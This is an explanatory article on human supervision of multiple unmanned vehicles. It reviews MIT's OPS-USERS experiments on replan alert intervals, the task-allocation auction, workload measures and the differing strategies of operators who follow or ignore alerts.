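# Supervising several unmanned vehicles at once: how replan alerts and operator strategies affect performance and workload

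## Background: one person supervising several unmanned vehicles

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that has nobody aboard and can carry out basic tasks by itself, such as flying to a point on a map and circling there. Armed forces use them for reconnaissance and strikes, and civilian agencies have used them to patrol borders, fight forest fires and survey polar ice. For about two decades, researchers, many with military funding, have worked on systems that let one person supervise several vehicles at once. In these systems, software called an automated planner does most of the detailed work, assigning tasks to the vehicles and scheduling them. From time to time a light or sound, called a replan alert, prompts the operator to review a new plan.

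The wish to have one person supervise several unmanned vehicles comes largely from the number of people that a single vehicle needs. Clausen's article for the US Air Force, *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities*, describes a mission crew of three for the Predator and Reaper aircraft (a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator), supported by people from more than 30 career fields. According to an old count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, one Predator or Reaper patrol took about 170 people and a patrol by the larger Global Hawk about 260, of whom some 160 analysed images. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, records that the Air Force had declared the staffing of unmanned aircraft its most critical staffing problem. In 2020 GAO,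 the audit office of the US Congress, was still recommending that the Air Force find a way to track whether it was recruiting and keeping enough people for these aircraft.

This is partly because the services rushed aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan that engineers had built as remotely operated prototypes, with little thought for which decisions a computer might take over. When troops used the aircraft in new ways, the usual response to the software's limits was to add staff. The Defense Science Board expected that computers could handle take-off, landing and navigation between waypoints, and that one operator could then manage several vehicles. The effect on total headcount is less certain, because about a third of the people supporting the Air Force's unmanned aircraft worked on sensor data, and using fewer operators would not directly reduce their number.

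### From steering to supervising

The operator's job also changes from steering to what engineers call supervisory control, which means directing automation by setting goals, monitoring and sometimes intervening. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, adopts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five supervisory roles: planning what the automation should do, instructing it, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the outcome, after which the cycle may start again. A pilot does all this too, but while flying the aircraft. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes the change as one from vehicle pilot to mission manager.

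Management by consent requires the operator's approval before the automation acts, whereas management by exception lets the automation act unless the operator overrules it. Replan alerts in the MIT experiments are a form of management by consent, because no plan reaches the vehicles until the operator approves it. The evidence that consent gives better results is mixed. Ruff and colleagues (2002), whose work Chen and colleagues review, tested people with one, two or four simulated aircraft and found that consent gave the highest mission efficiency, measured as targets destroyed per missile fired. However, when the automation was right only 95% of the time, participants worked harder because they double-checked it. A 2004 study by the same group found no significant advantage for consent, and participants hardly used the automation.

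The number of vehicles that one person can supervise also varies, depending largely on how much manual work each vehicle requires. The same review cites an experiment in which operators could direct 16 missiles before their performance fell, close to the 17 aircraft suggested by studies of air traffic controllers. Other studies found smaller numbers.

### Commanding vehicles and setting goals

In vehicle-based control, the operator gives each vehicle its own orders. In goal-based control, the operator specifies the tasks, and the planner assigns each one to a vehicle and schedules it. Suppose an operator suspects there is an enemy boat in a distant bay. With vehicle-based control, the operator picks an aircraft, checks its fuel and other duties, and sends it there. With goal-based control, the operator marks the bay on the map as an area to search and gives the task a priority. The planner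 then adds the search to a vehicle's schedule, perhaps moving other tasks to make room.

Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, make nearly the same distinction. In what they call sequencing, a person instructs one robot, neglects it while attending to the next, and returns to it later. In the playbook style, the person gives orders to groups. Sequencing works only while each robot can operate unattended until its turn. In one of their experiments, 23 people guided three simulated robots to a series of goals. The researchers had measured how each robot's performance fell with neglect, and used this to predict how long the job would take if people served the robots in turn. In the most complex of three environments, with at least two of the robots under remote control, people did better than predicted. They had stopped taking turns and instead spread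 the robots out, sent whichever robot was near a goal, and ignored goals that were far from any robot, much like a zone defence in team sports. Some people will start to manage the group when the load is high enough, even if the designers intended them to manage one robot at a time.

Clare cites a more direct comparison, in which goal-based control kept workload lower than vehicle-based control when demands were high, with comparable mission performance. But goal-based control can also limit the operator's control over the vehicles. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes OPS-USERS, the test bed behind most of the experiments on replan alerts. The operator chooses the tasks, and the vehicles divide them among themselves. This spares the operator from working out which vehicle does what, but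 the operator cannot change the assignments directly, command a single vehicle or switch the planner off. If the planner handles a situation badly, the operator can only change the tasks and have it compute a new plan.

### Why planners are brittle

Dividing tasks among different vehicles, with limited fuel and time and moving targets, is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best plan quickly in every case. Automated planners therefore look for a good plan instead, and a plan that was good a minute ago may be poor after a target moves. Faster computers help with this, but not with the deeper difficulty of defining "good" for a planner.

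A planner ranks plans by an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score. In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures something about the plan, such as the number of tasks it covers or the fuel it burns, and each w is the weight the designers gave that quantity. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planning algorithms typically use only variables that designers identified at the start, with set weights. If no x represents the weather, a plan that sends an aircraft into a storm can score as well as one that sends it around the storm.

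Engineers call such a planner brittle because it can do very well in situations its designers foresaw and fail badly in others. Clare lists weather changes, vehicle failures, unexpected target movements and new mission objectives among the events that cause trouble. Designers must also decide how far ahead a planner looks. A planner with a short horizon may keep the vehicles searching nearby and leave a far corner of the map unvisited.

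Designers can add some of the missing variables, but a longer list does not enable them to anticipate every scenario, and Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, trace brittleness to that inability. Clare (2010), in an earlier master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, cites a further difficulty raised by Howe and colleagues, who developed a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network. They argued that people probably do not judge a schedule by adding up its merits in fixed proportions, and that the algorithm lacks some of the information it would need. A formula that designers write in advance can therefore hardly express everything the person wants.

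People review plans because keeping a person in the loop is the typical "safety valve", as Smith and colleagues call it. There is some evidence that people improve the plans. In a vehicle routing study that Clare describes, people who intervened in an algorithm's work could get better results than the algorithm produced alone, though their methods and success varied.

Two other studies, both in the review by Chen and colleagues, are less encouraging. Manzey and colleagues gave participants a fault-diagnosis aid that was occasionally wrong, and about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In a study by Muthard and Wickens, pilots monitoring flight plans noticed only about 30% of the changes that should have led to a revision. The pilots were more likely to stay with an outdated plan when they had an unreliable aid than when they had no aid. Neither study involved a fleet of unmanned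 vehicles, but they suggest that making someone responsible for reviewing a plan does not ensure that its problems are noticed.

### Task load, workload and situation awareness

How well an operator reviews a plan depends partly on what else the operator has to do. Task load means the demands the mission and the system place on the operator, such as targets to identify, messages to answer and alerts. Workload means the effort the operator spends meeting those demands. Two people with the same task load can have different workloads. For example, an operator who ignores half of the alerts reduces their workload without changing the task load. Clare draws on an idea from the psychologists Yerkes and Dodson that performance improves with workload up to a point and then declines.

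Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, defined it in 1995 as having three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an operator may see that an aircraft is low on fuel, understand that it must soon leave the target it is tracking, and foresee that the target will escape unless another vehicle takes over. Clare particularly emphasizes perception when an operator supervises a planner, since an operator who has not noticed a change has no reason to step in.

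Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers use stand-ins. The most common in the MIT experiments is utilization:

utilization = time busy with recorded tasks ÷ total mission time

Cummings and colleagues counted operators as busy while they created search tasks, identified targets, approved weapon launches, used the chat window or replanned. They did not count monitoring. An operator who spends 270 seconds of a ten-minute mission on the listed tasks has a utilization of 45%. Earlier research had suggested that performance can drop significantly when utilization exceeds about 70%.

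Utilization is a popular measure largely because software can log it without disturbing the operator. But it counts watching the map as idle time, even though this may be among the more tiring parts of a mission. It also excludes the effort of noticing, considering and ignoring an alert, while including any review of the planner's proposal, however easy. Low utilization is therefore weak evidence that the operator had attention to spare.

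Operators can also rate their own workload. The best-known scale for this is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Despite its name, it measures workload in the sense used here. People rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and their own performance. These ratings can capture the strain of silent watching, but they depend on memory and on what each person means by "high". A single rating after a mission also cannot show when the strain occurred.

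In his master's thesis, Clare measured workload using utilization, a self-rating from 1 to 5, and a secondary task that timed how quickly operators reacted to messages, on the assumption that people with spare capacity react sooner. These measures can disagree. His experiment with 30 participants compared three versions of a planning interface and found no significant difference in workload, but operators using one version had more spare mental capacity.

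### What alerts bring and what they cost

An alert can draw an operator's attention to something they would otherwise notice late. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. The robot sometimes got stuck, and people were slower to deal with this when it followed a path by itself than when they steered it, presumably because they had turned to the arithmetic. The difference disappeared when a beep and a flashing icon alerted them.

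A prompt also draws attention away from other tasks. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which instant messages interrupted people supervising simulated Tomahawk missiles, who had poorer situation awareness when they returned to the task. In another experiment, switching between tasks slowed responses by several seconds. A flash can also make people miss a change elsewhere on the screen. Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants to watch video from an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle, and to report whenever the icon of a target they had already found jumped to a new place on the map. Their accuracy was very low, especially when the ground vehicle stopped at the same time and its status bar flashed. The timing of interruptions probably matters as well as their number, since they are most disruptive while a person is forming a plan or judging a result.

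Frequent replan alerts let the operator apply human judgement to the plan, but they take attention from identifying targets and watching the mission, which the operator needs to do to have a basis for that judgement. The planner in OPS-USERS can typically produce a plan with a better score every ten seconds. An operator who reviewed every plan would have time for little else, but if the operator reviewed none, there would be no human check on the planner.

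Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from laboratory experiments, in which volunteers run simulated missions while researchers vary the alerts and keep other conditions the same. These experiments can show how the alerts affect operators, at least novices; Clare recruited students and researchers because the idea was too new to have experts. Researchers use mathematical and computer models to extend the results to untested conditions, but errors in the underlying data can make the models wrong too. Field trials involve real vehicles, weather and radio links, but they are scarce and seldom allow such clean comparisons. The Defense Science Board said researchers relied on simulation because capable vehicles and experiments are expensive and field trials take a long time.

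## How a replan alert is produced and answered

OPS-USERS is short for Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance ("UxV" means an unmanned vehicle of any type). Researchers at MIT developed it with the company Aurora Flight Sciences, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They designed it for a soldier in the field who supervises the vehicles from a laptop. OPS-USERS runs as a simulation, but people have also used the same displays to control small real aircraft and ground vehicles.

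### The mission and the operator's tasks

The operator supervises four vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. The mission is to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. The version that Clare and colleagues used to study the planner's goals has ten targets, all tanks or boats. Three are friendly, three are hostile, and four are of unknown allegiance until intelligence arrives during the mission. All ten are hidden from the operator at first and move along set paths at about 5% of the armed aircraft's cruising speed.

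When a vehicle finds a target, an alert prompts the operator to look at the sensor image, label the target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and give it a high, medium or low priority. If the operator thinks the vehicles are neglecting part of the map, they can right-click there to create a search task. A simulated command centre uses a chat window to send intelligence, changes of priority, permission to fire and questions about the state of the mission. The operator must also approve every weapon launch. Replanning is in addition to these tasks, so the operator often has something else to do when a replan alert arrives.

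In the simulation, sensors never miss a target in view or report one that is not there, and nothing can destroy the vehicles. Cummings and colleagues add that the planner does not account for uncertainty about a vehicle's health or about whether it will complete a task. On a real mission, a faulty sensor or a failing engine would be a good reason to overrule a plan, so the experiments probably give operators fewer chances to improve on the planner.

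### How the vehicles search and track

The main screen is a map on which grey shading shows where undiscovered targets may be. The shading comes from a grid in which each cell has a probability of containing at least one such target. When a vehicle's sensor passes over a cell, the software lowers the probability:

new probability = old probability × (1 − fraction of the cell observed)

A cell with a probability of 20% falls to 10% if the sensor covers half of it, and to zero if the sensor covers it all. It does not stay at zero, because a target may move in from next door. The software estimates the chance of this at each time step:

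chance of moving into a given neighbouring cell = target speed × time step ÷ (number of open neighbouring cells × cell width)

Suppose the cells are 100 metres wide and a target moves at 2 metres per second. If four neighbouring cells are open, the target has a 0.5% chance of entering each one in the next second. Searched areas therefore gradually turn grey again.

A vehicle with time to spare before its next task can use this map to search by itself. Its software compares possible routes and chooses the one most likely to reveal new targets, not counting cells that another vehicle is already due to observe. Computing time grows exponentially with route length, so in the experiment by Cummings and colleagues the software planned only four waypoints ahead. The operator can compensate for this limit by creating search tasks.

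Better software can also take a longer view. Whitten's 2010 master's thesis, *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, compared the OPS-USERS search method with one that considers more of the map. The second method found more targets, with and without a simulated human operator. Human search tasks may therefore help in OPS-USERS partly because its search method is limited, and operators might have less to add to a better one.

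Vehicles do not usually stay with a target after finding it, because this would leave too few for other work. When a vehicle finishes tracking a target, its software schedules another visit based on how quickly the estimate of the target's position will go out of date. If no vehicle returns in time, the software treats the target as lost, and the search for it begins again. The software also schedules refuelling without involving the operator.

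### How the vehicles divide the tasks

Each vehicle carries its own copy of the planning software, and the copies divide the tasks through an auction called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Choi, Brunet and How (2009) presented it in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* as a generalization of a simpler auction that gives each vehicle one task. With the bundle algorithm, a vehicle can take on a series of tasks, known as a bundle.

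The auction alternates between two phases. During task selection, each vehicle puts together a bundle of tasks and bids on each one. The bid is the number of points the task would add to the score of that vehicle's plan, given the tasks already in its bundle. During conflict resolution, the vehicles exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. The vehicles then select tasks again based on what they won and lost, and continue until nothing changes.

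Suppose that a plane and a helicopter have three tasks to divide: tracking a boat, searching a bay and tracking a tank. The numbers here are made up for illustration. In the first round, the vehicles make these bids:

| | Track the boat | Search the bay | Track the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Helicopter | 3 | 10 | 7 |

The plane's software picks the boat first, for 12 points, and then the bay, for 9. The plane would then reach the tank late, so the tank adds only 4 points. The helicopter's software picks the bay, then the tank, then the boat. When the vehicles compare bids, the plane wins the boat and the helicopter wins the bay and the tank, for a total of 29 points.

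However, the plane's bid of 4 for the tank was based on searching the bay first. Without that detour, the plane would reach the tank sooner, and tracking the tank would add 8 points. In the second round, the plane bids 8 and takes the tank from the helicopter, which had bid 7. The plane now has the boat and the tank, the helicopter has the bay, and the total is 30 points. In the third round, neither vehicle can outbid the other, so the auction ends.

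A vehicle in the auction needs to know only the others' bids, not their positions or fuel levels. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the auction takes less than a second. It always ends with at most one vehicle assigned to each task, provided that messages can pass between all the vehicles, but it does not always find the best plan. It is less suited to missions in which the value of one task depends on whether or when a vehicle does another. Whitten developed a version for these missions that treats the links between tasks as constraints. In a complex simulated mission, its plans scored up to three times as high as those of the basic auction.

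### What the operator approves

The operator approves only the list of tasks, which in the example above would contain the boat, the bay and the tank. A computer at the ground station runs its own version of the planner to work out which tasks the vehicles can fit in and how well the plan would score. Once the operator approves the list, the ground station sends only this list, in order of priority, to the vehicles, which then hold the auction.

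Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, call the approved task list the strategic-level plan and the assignment of tasks to vehicles the tactical-level plan. The vehicles can change the assignments without asking the operator. If the helicopter ends up closer to the tank and the plane closer to the bay, they can swap the two tasks. They can do this faster than a person could approve it, and even when they have lost contact with the ground station. Replan alerts therefore concern only changes to the task list, and the vehicles can still reassign tasks among themselves when the operator ignores an alert.

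The drawback is that an operator who knows the helicopter has the better camera for a target cannot reserve that target for the helicopter. More recently, Guillet, Grand, Lesire and colleagues extended the bundle algorithm to allow bids on behalf of other vehicles. A person can use these bids to influence assignments, and designers can set the degree of control anywhere from fully decentralized to fully human. The team has tested this in simulations with several robots.

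### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the vehicles are carrying out a plan with a score of 100 when the boat finds a new target. The operator labels it hostile and gives it a high priority. The current plan does not include this target, so the planner looks for a plan that does. In the original version of OPS-USERS, a plan scores well if it covers many tasks, especially high-priority ones, and gets vehicles to them without long delays. In later experiments, some operators could change these goals. The planner finds a plan with a score of 112.

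The ground station compares this 12% improvement with the improvement threshold, which is how much better a new plan must score to trigger an alert. The threshold is 10% in the version that Cummings and colleagues describe and 5% in the later version that Clare used. A score of 112 would trigger an alert in both versions, but a score of 107 would do so only in the later one. A graph in the corner of the map shows the scores of the current and proposed plans, so an attentive operator may see an alert coming.

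The replan button then turns green and flashes, and a sound plays. The operator might finish answering a chat message before clicking the button to open the Schedule Comparison Tool. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the tool and the map shared one screen, so operators could not watch the map while reviewing a plan.

The tool shows three plans as coloured shapes side by side. Grey is the current plan, green is the planner's proposal, and blue is a working plan that the operator can change. The upper part of each shape shows how much of the map the vehicles would search, and the lower part shows the percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that the plan includes. A fuller shape means a better plan, but only on these measures. The designers wanted operators to be able to compare the plans at a glance, without remembering or calculating anything.

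The working plan starts out identical to the proposal. Suppose the proposal includes the new target but leaves out the search of the bay. The operator can ask "what if" by dragging the search into a large triangle in the middle of the screen, which makes the planner try to fit it in. If the planner succeeds, the blue shape changes to show the effect on the rest of the plan. If there is too little time or fuel, or if higher-priority tasks need the vehicles, the search pops back out of the triangle. The operator can try other tasks in the same way before accepting a plan or cancelling. Cancelling leaves the current plan in force.

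An operator can also open the tool without an alert. This is useful after creating a search task or receiving news over the chat, because the change may matter to the mission without raising the planner's score by 5% or 10%.

### What happens when the operator ignores an alert

If the operator does not respond to an alert, the vehicles continue with the last plan the operator approved. They still avoid obstacles, refuel and swap tasks when useful. The new plan does not take effect automatically.

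If the operator ignores an alert, the vehicles don't receive the new tasks, because the ground station sends them only tasks from an approved plan. In the example, the vehicles may not track or attack the hostile target until the operator next approves a plan, and by then it may have moved away. Meanwhile, a vehicle that could have taken on the new task may have spare time to search. Cummings and colleagues suggest that this is why vehicles search more when plans change less often. Ignoring an alert can therefore delay an attack but help the search, so whether it was a mistake depends on what the mission most needs at that moment.

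### Threshold, alert interval and actual replanning interval

The improvement threshold is a difference in score between two plans. The alert interval is the time between consecutive alerts. The actual replanning interval is the time between the operator's reviews of a plan, whether or not an alert prompted them. Clare, Maere and Cummings count it as replanning whenever the operator opens the Schedule Comparison Tool to compare plans, even if the operator then keeps the current plan.

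Suppose the threshold is 10%, alerts arrive every 30 seconds, and the operator responds to every second one. The actual replanning interval is then 60 seconds. With the same threshold and alert interval, another operator who opens the tool every 15 seconds regardless of the alerts has an actual replanning interval of 15 seconds. An experiment that changes the alert interval therefore changes how often operators review plans only to the extent that they follow the alerts.

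In everyday use, the threshold would largely determine the alert interval. A higher threshold would produce fewer alerts about plans that are hardly worth the interruption, but also fewer about useful plans. Other warning systems have a similar trade-off between missed and false alerts. Cummings and colleagues point out that a planner rates a plan as better even if it scores only 1% higher, whereas people are often content with a plan that is good enough.

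The experiments with fixed intervals removed this link between threshold and interval. The researchers held new plans back until 30, 45 or 120 seconds had passed, give or take about five seconds, instead of announcing one every ten seconds or so. (In a later experiment, operators could set the interval themselves with an on-screen control, the Replan Interval Dial.) With a fixed interval, everyone in a given condition received alerts at the same rate, so the researchers could compare the effects of different rates. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that a planner in actual use would be unlikely to produce plans at such regular intervals. Real alerts might come in bursts when several things change at once, which is also when the operator is likely to be busiest. The experiments with fixed intervals did not test how operators would cope with that.

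### How much time the alerts take

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why the interval matters. The mission lasts 600 seconds, the operator responds to every alert, and each review takes 12 seconds.

| Alert interval | Number of alerts | Time spent on reviews | Share of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 | 240 seconds | 40% |
| 45 seconds | 13 | 156 seconds | 26% |
| 120 seconds | 5 | 60 seconds | 10% |

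If the planner offered every plan it could produce, one every ten seconds, the operator would have to review 60 plans. That would take 720 seconds, which is longer than the mission.

With alerts every 30 seconds, reviews take up 40% of the mission. Performance can drop above 70% utilization, so the operator has 30% left for identifying targets, creating search tasks, answering messages and approving launches. With alerts every 120 seconds, 60% is left for these tasks. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested the three intervals with human operators in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* and found that rapid replanning can cause high workload and worse results.

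The length of a review matters as much as the number of alerts. An operator who gets an alert every 30 seconds and takes 21 seconds to review each one, asking a few "what if" questions, spends 70% of the mission replanning. Ignoring some alerts can reduce the load. If each review takes 12 seconds, responding to only half of the alerts would cut the share of the mission spent replanning from 40% to 20%. The button would still flash 20 times, however, and the 20% excludes the time it takes to notice an alert, decide to ignore it and return to the previous task.

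The calculation also assumes that a review takes equally long at every interval. More may have changed after 120 seconds than after 30, so the operator may need longer to understand the new plan. If each review took 24 seconds at the longest interval, the five reviews would take up 20% of the mission, still half the share taken up by 12-second reviews at the shortest interval.

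## Experiments with alerts at fixed intervals

Time spent on reviews harms the mission only if the operator could have used it better. In their 2010 experiment, Cummings and colleagues varied the interval between alerts to see how it affected workload and mission results. Thirty-one people each completed three ten-minute missions in OPS-USERS, one with alerts every 30 seconds, one every 45 and one every 120 seconds.

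The researchers varied the order of the intervals between participants so that practice would not favour any one interval. They also used a different scenario of similar difficulty each time, so that nobody could remember where the targets were. Participants trained for about half an hour, with a slide tutorial followed by a practice session. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a master's thesis by one of the researchers (Hart, 2010), adds that each mission had ten hidden targets and was designed to produce a utilization of 70%.

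More frequent alerts led to higher workload and worse mission results. Every participant worked at all three intervals, so differences in ability between participants can't explain this. Later accounts differ slightly on the cause. Clare and colleagues attribute the decline to how often the system prompted operators, while Clare's master's thesis attributes it to how often the operators replanned. The difference matters because the researchers set the alert interval, but the operators decided when to open the Schedule Comparison Tool. Frequent replanning might go with poor results because it takes time, or because operators replan more to try to rescue missions that are going badly.

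Cummings and colleagues put part of the blame on operators' choices. Some operators ignored the alerts and made rapid replans of their own, which the researchers say increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

### Consenters, mixed consenters and dissenters

Only nine of the 31 participants reviewed plans more or less when the alerts prompted them. The researchers found this through cluster analysis, a family of statistical methods that put people with similar measurements into the same group, without anyone deciding beforehand where one group ends and the next begins. The following made-up numbers of reviews per mission show the kind of pattern that such an analysis can pick up:

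| Operator | Alerts every 30 seconds | Alerts every 45 seconds | Alerts every 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every alert | 20 | 13 | 5 |
| Follows some alerts and adds reviews | 22 | 18 | 12 |
| Replans every 20 seconds regardless | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The alert interval has a large effect on operators who follow the alerts, a smaller one on those who sometimes follow them and none on those who ignore them. Cummings and colleagues called the nine people who followed the alerts consenters. The other 22 were either mixed consenters, who followed the alerts some of the time, or dissenters, who essentially ignored them. Clare and colleagues report that at least a third of the participants ignored the set intervals.

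The word "consenter" can mislead because it refers to when people reviewed plans, not whether they liked them. Consenters changed about 30% of the planner's proposals, usually by asking "what if" and making small adjustments. A dissenter could open the tool at odd times and still accept whatever the planner proposed.

Even the consenters did not follow the alerts exactly. Hart reports that they replanned more often than prompted when alerts came only every 120 seconds, and takes this as a sign that people find a low workload hard to tolerate. They may also have replanned early for a practical reason, since an operator who had just labelled a target hostile might well not want to wait up to 120 seconds, a fifth of the mission, before sending the vehicles after it. The consenters' actual replanning intervals differed less between missions than the alert intervals did.

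Consenters played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, and Cummings and colleagues found that negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft were associated with poor performance. With 31 participants, the effects of these traits are hard to separate. Someone who plays games often may be quicker with a mouse, more used to obeying prompts on a screen, or more interested in a task that looks like a game. Frustration may also have contributed, since Clare reports that the planner frustrated about 35% of participants.

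### Whether following the alerts helps

The consenters performed significantly better than the other 22 participants and, according to Clare, had a lower workload. Following the alerts might help, because an operator who opens the tool every 20 seconds has less time to identify targets and will find little new in many of those reviews, but this comparison does not prove that operators should follow them.

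But the researchers identified the consenters afterwards from their behaviour rather than assigning people to that role, so the same qualities that led them to follow the alerts may also have made them good at the mission. A skilled operator can finish reviewing a target quickly and be ready for the next alert, while a slower operator is still busy. The skilled operator would then look more cooperative and get better results, even if following the alerts made no difference.

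Motivation could have the same effect. In his doctoral thesis, Clare describes the participants in the later analysis of the consenters as "motivated human operators". Motivated people are likely to follow instructions and to watch the map closely. How much this matters depends on what the participants thought they were supposed to do. Cummings and colleagues write that only about a third of them followed instructions to review plans at the set intervals. In his earlier account, Clare stresses that operators could replan whenever they wished. If the instruction was firm, being a consenter partly reflects having paid attention during training, but if it was loose, the dissenters were using an option the researchers had given them.

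Poor performance could also be a cause of ignored alerts rather than a result. An operator with three unlabelled targets and an unanswered chat message may sensibly let the replan button flash. This could explain some of the mixed consenters' behaviour. It is a less natural explanation for dissenters who replanned more often than they were prompted to, because the extra replanning added to their work.

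An experiment could randomly assign half of the participants a replan button that works only after an alert, and the rest a button that works at any time. If the restricted group did better, this would be good evidence that keeping to the alerts helps. The fixed-interval experiments did not include such a test, so they do not show how much a dissenter would gain by becoming a consenter.

### Comparing consenters with a fully obedient operator

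To test whether consenters or dissenters improved on what the planner could do by itself, Cummings and colleagues had one person run 27 missions, nine at each alert interval, while adding as little as possible. This person opened the Schedule Comparison Tool at every alert, accepted the proposed plan unchanged and never created a search task. The responses generally took less than half a second.

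The researchers compared these missions with those of the nine consenters, who had each completed one at every interval:

| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more; clearly better at 30 and 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more; over 20% more at every interval |
| Time that found targets were tracked | No measurable gain |
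| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The gains in searching were large, but "up to" refers to the interval with the biggest gain, and the missions had few targets. For example, if the obedient operator's vehicles found four of ten targets, a 50% improvement would mean finding two more.

With alerts every 120 seconds, consenters found more targets without searching more of the map. Cummings and colleagues suggest that people were better at judging where to search and when to go back. For example, if the boat has searched a bay and found nothing, returning five minutes later adds little to the area covered but may reveal a target that has since moved in.

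The vehicles needed little help with tracking. They kept track of the targets they had found between 79% and 99% of the time, and the operator could influence this only indirectly, for example by helping to find a lost target. The researchers caution that the planner might not do as well with other numbers of targets and vehicles. Destroying a hostile target also followed fixed rules. Once the operator had labelled it, the armed aircraft shadowed it until the order to fire came. The researchers still assign this task to people and automation together, because a person must decide whether to release a weapon. This reason concerns responsibility, so it would hold even though the consenters destroyed no more targets than the obedient operator.

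Unlike the obedient operator, consenters changed some of the plans and created search tasks, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. Search tasks seem the likelier source of most of it, because they make up for the planner's short view of the map. Someone who created good search tasks and then accepted every plan unchanged might have done just as well as the consenters. That operator would still have to approve plans after replan alerts, but might not need to spend time comparing and adjusting them.

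The researchers used the consenters because they performed best among the participants, so their results show what a good operator can add to this planner after half an hour of training. A typical participant probably added less, and some may have added nothing. Comparing the obedient operator with all 31 participants would have better shown what to expect from people in general.

One person completed all 27 of the obedient operator's missions. The researchers did this to keep response times steady, which makes sense for a role that requires almost no judgement. But the operator still had to label targets and approve weapon launches, and one person's speed at this may not be typical. The operator also got far more practice than someone who completed three missions, and had more attention to spare if each review took half a second. These advantages make the consenters' lead in searching more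 impressive. They also mean that the consenters' judgement could have helped slightly, even though the number of targets destroyed was equal.

There is also a statistical problem. Cummings and colleagues describe an analysis that accounts for each person's repeated missions, but their reported degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations, fit an analysis that treats the consenters' 27 missions as if 27 different people had completed them. A person who searches well in one mission will probably search well in the next, so the tests may make the consenters' lead look more certain than it is. The same error would tend to make differences between intervals harder to detect, because such an analysis doesn't compare each person with themselves, which usually makes these differences easier to detect.

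### How the interval affects the planner

The obedient operator's missions also help to test the obvious explanation for why people in the original experiment do worse with alerts every 30 seconds, which is that the reviews take up too much of their attention. This operator responds in half a second, so even 20 responses take up only about ten seconds of a ten-minute mission. The attention spent on reviews therefore cannot explain much about this operator's results.

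Yet the area searched in the obedient operator's missions increased steadily as the interval grew longer, probably because the vehicles had more spare time to search while new tasks waited for approval. Some of the poor results with frequent alerts may therefore have come from vehicles having less time to search rather than from operators being overloaded.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because the analysis of both groups together found no significant overall effect of the interval on the area searched. The consenters also showed a different pattern, searching less of the map and finding fewer targets with alerts every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds, but doing about as well at 45 seconds as at 120. If longer intervals helped only by giving the vehicles more time to search, one might expect the consenters to keep improving beyond 45 seconds too. They may have reached the limit of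 what their guidance could achieve, or weakened the interval's effect by replanning before the alerts came.

Longer intervals between alerts can also delay new tasks. Suppose that an operator approves plans only when alerted, and that new tasks arise at random moments. With alerts every 30 seconds, a task waits 15 seconds on average before the operator can approve it. With alerts every 120 seconds, it waits a minute on average and may wait almost two. Nevertheless, the number of hostile targets destroyed did not differ significantly between the intervals. The missions may have left enough time to catch up. A count of targets destroyed by the end also does not measure how long each one remained a threat, and a minute's delay could matter a great deal on a real mission.

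Cummings and colleagues conclude that the best interval probably depends on the situation, and warn that choosing it to suit the planner could have unintended consequences. To separate the effect on the operator from the effect on the vehicles, researchers could vary only how often they ask the operator to review a plan, and release new tasks to the vehicles on a fixed schedule. If frequent alerts still led to worse results, the operator's attention would be the likelier cause.

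### The consenters' workload

The consenters' average utilization was 44%, well below the design target of 70%. The alert interval had no significant effect on utilization, even though fewer alerts should mean less time spent on reviews.

There are several possible reasons for this. Consenters replanned more often than prompted at the longest interval, so they saved less time than the number of alerts suggests. They may also have spent that time creating search tasks, which count towards utilization too. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The result was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.08), and a test comparing each person's missions with one another might have detected a difference.

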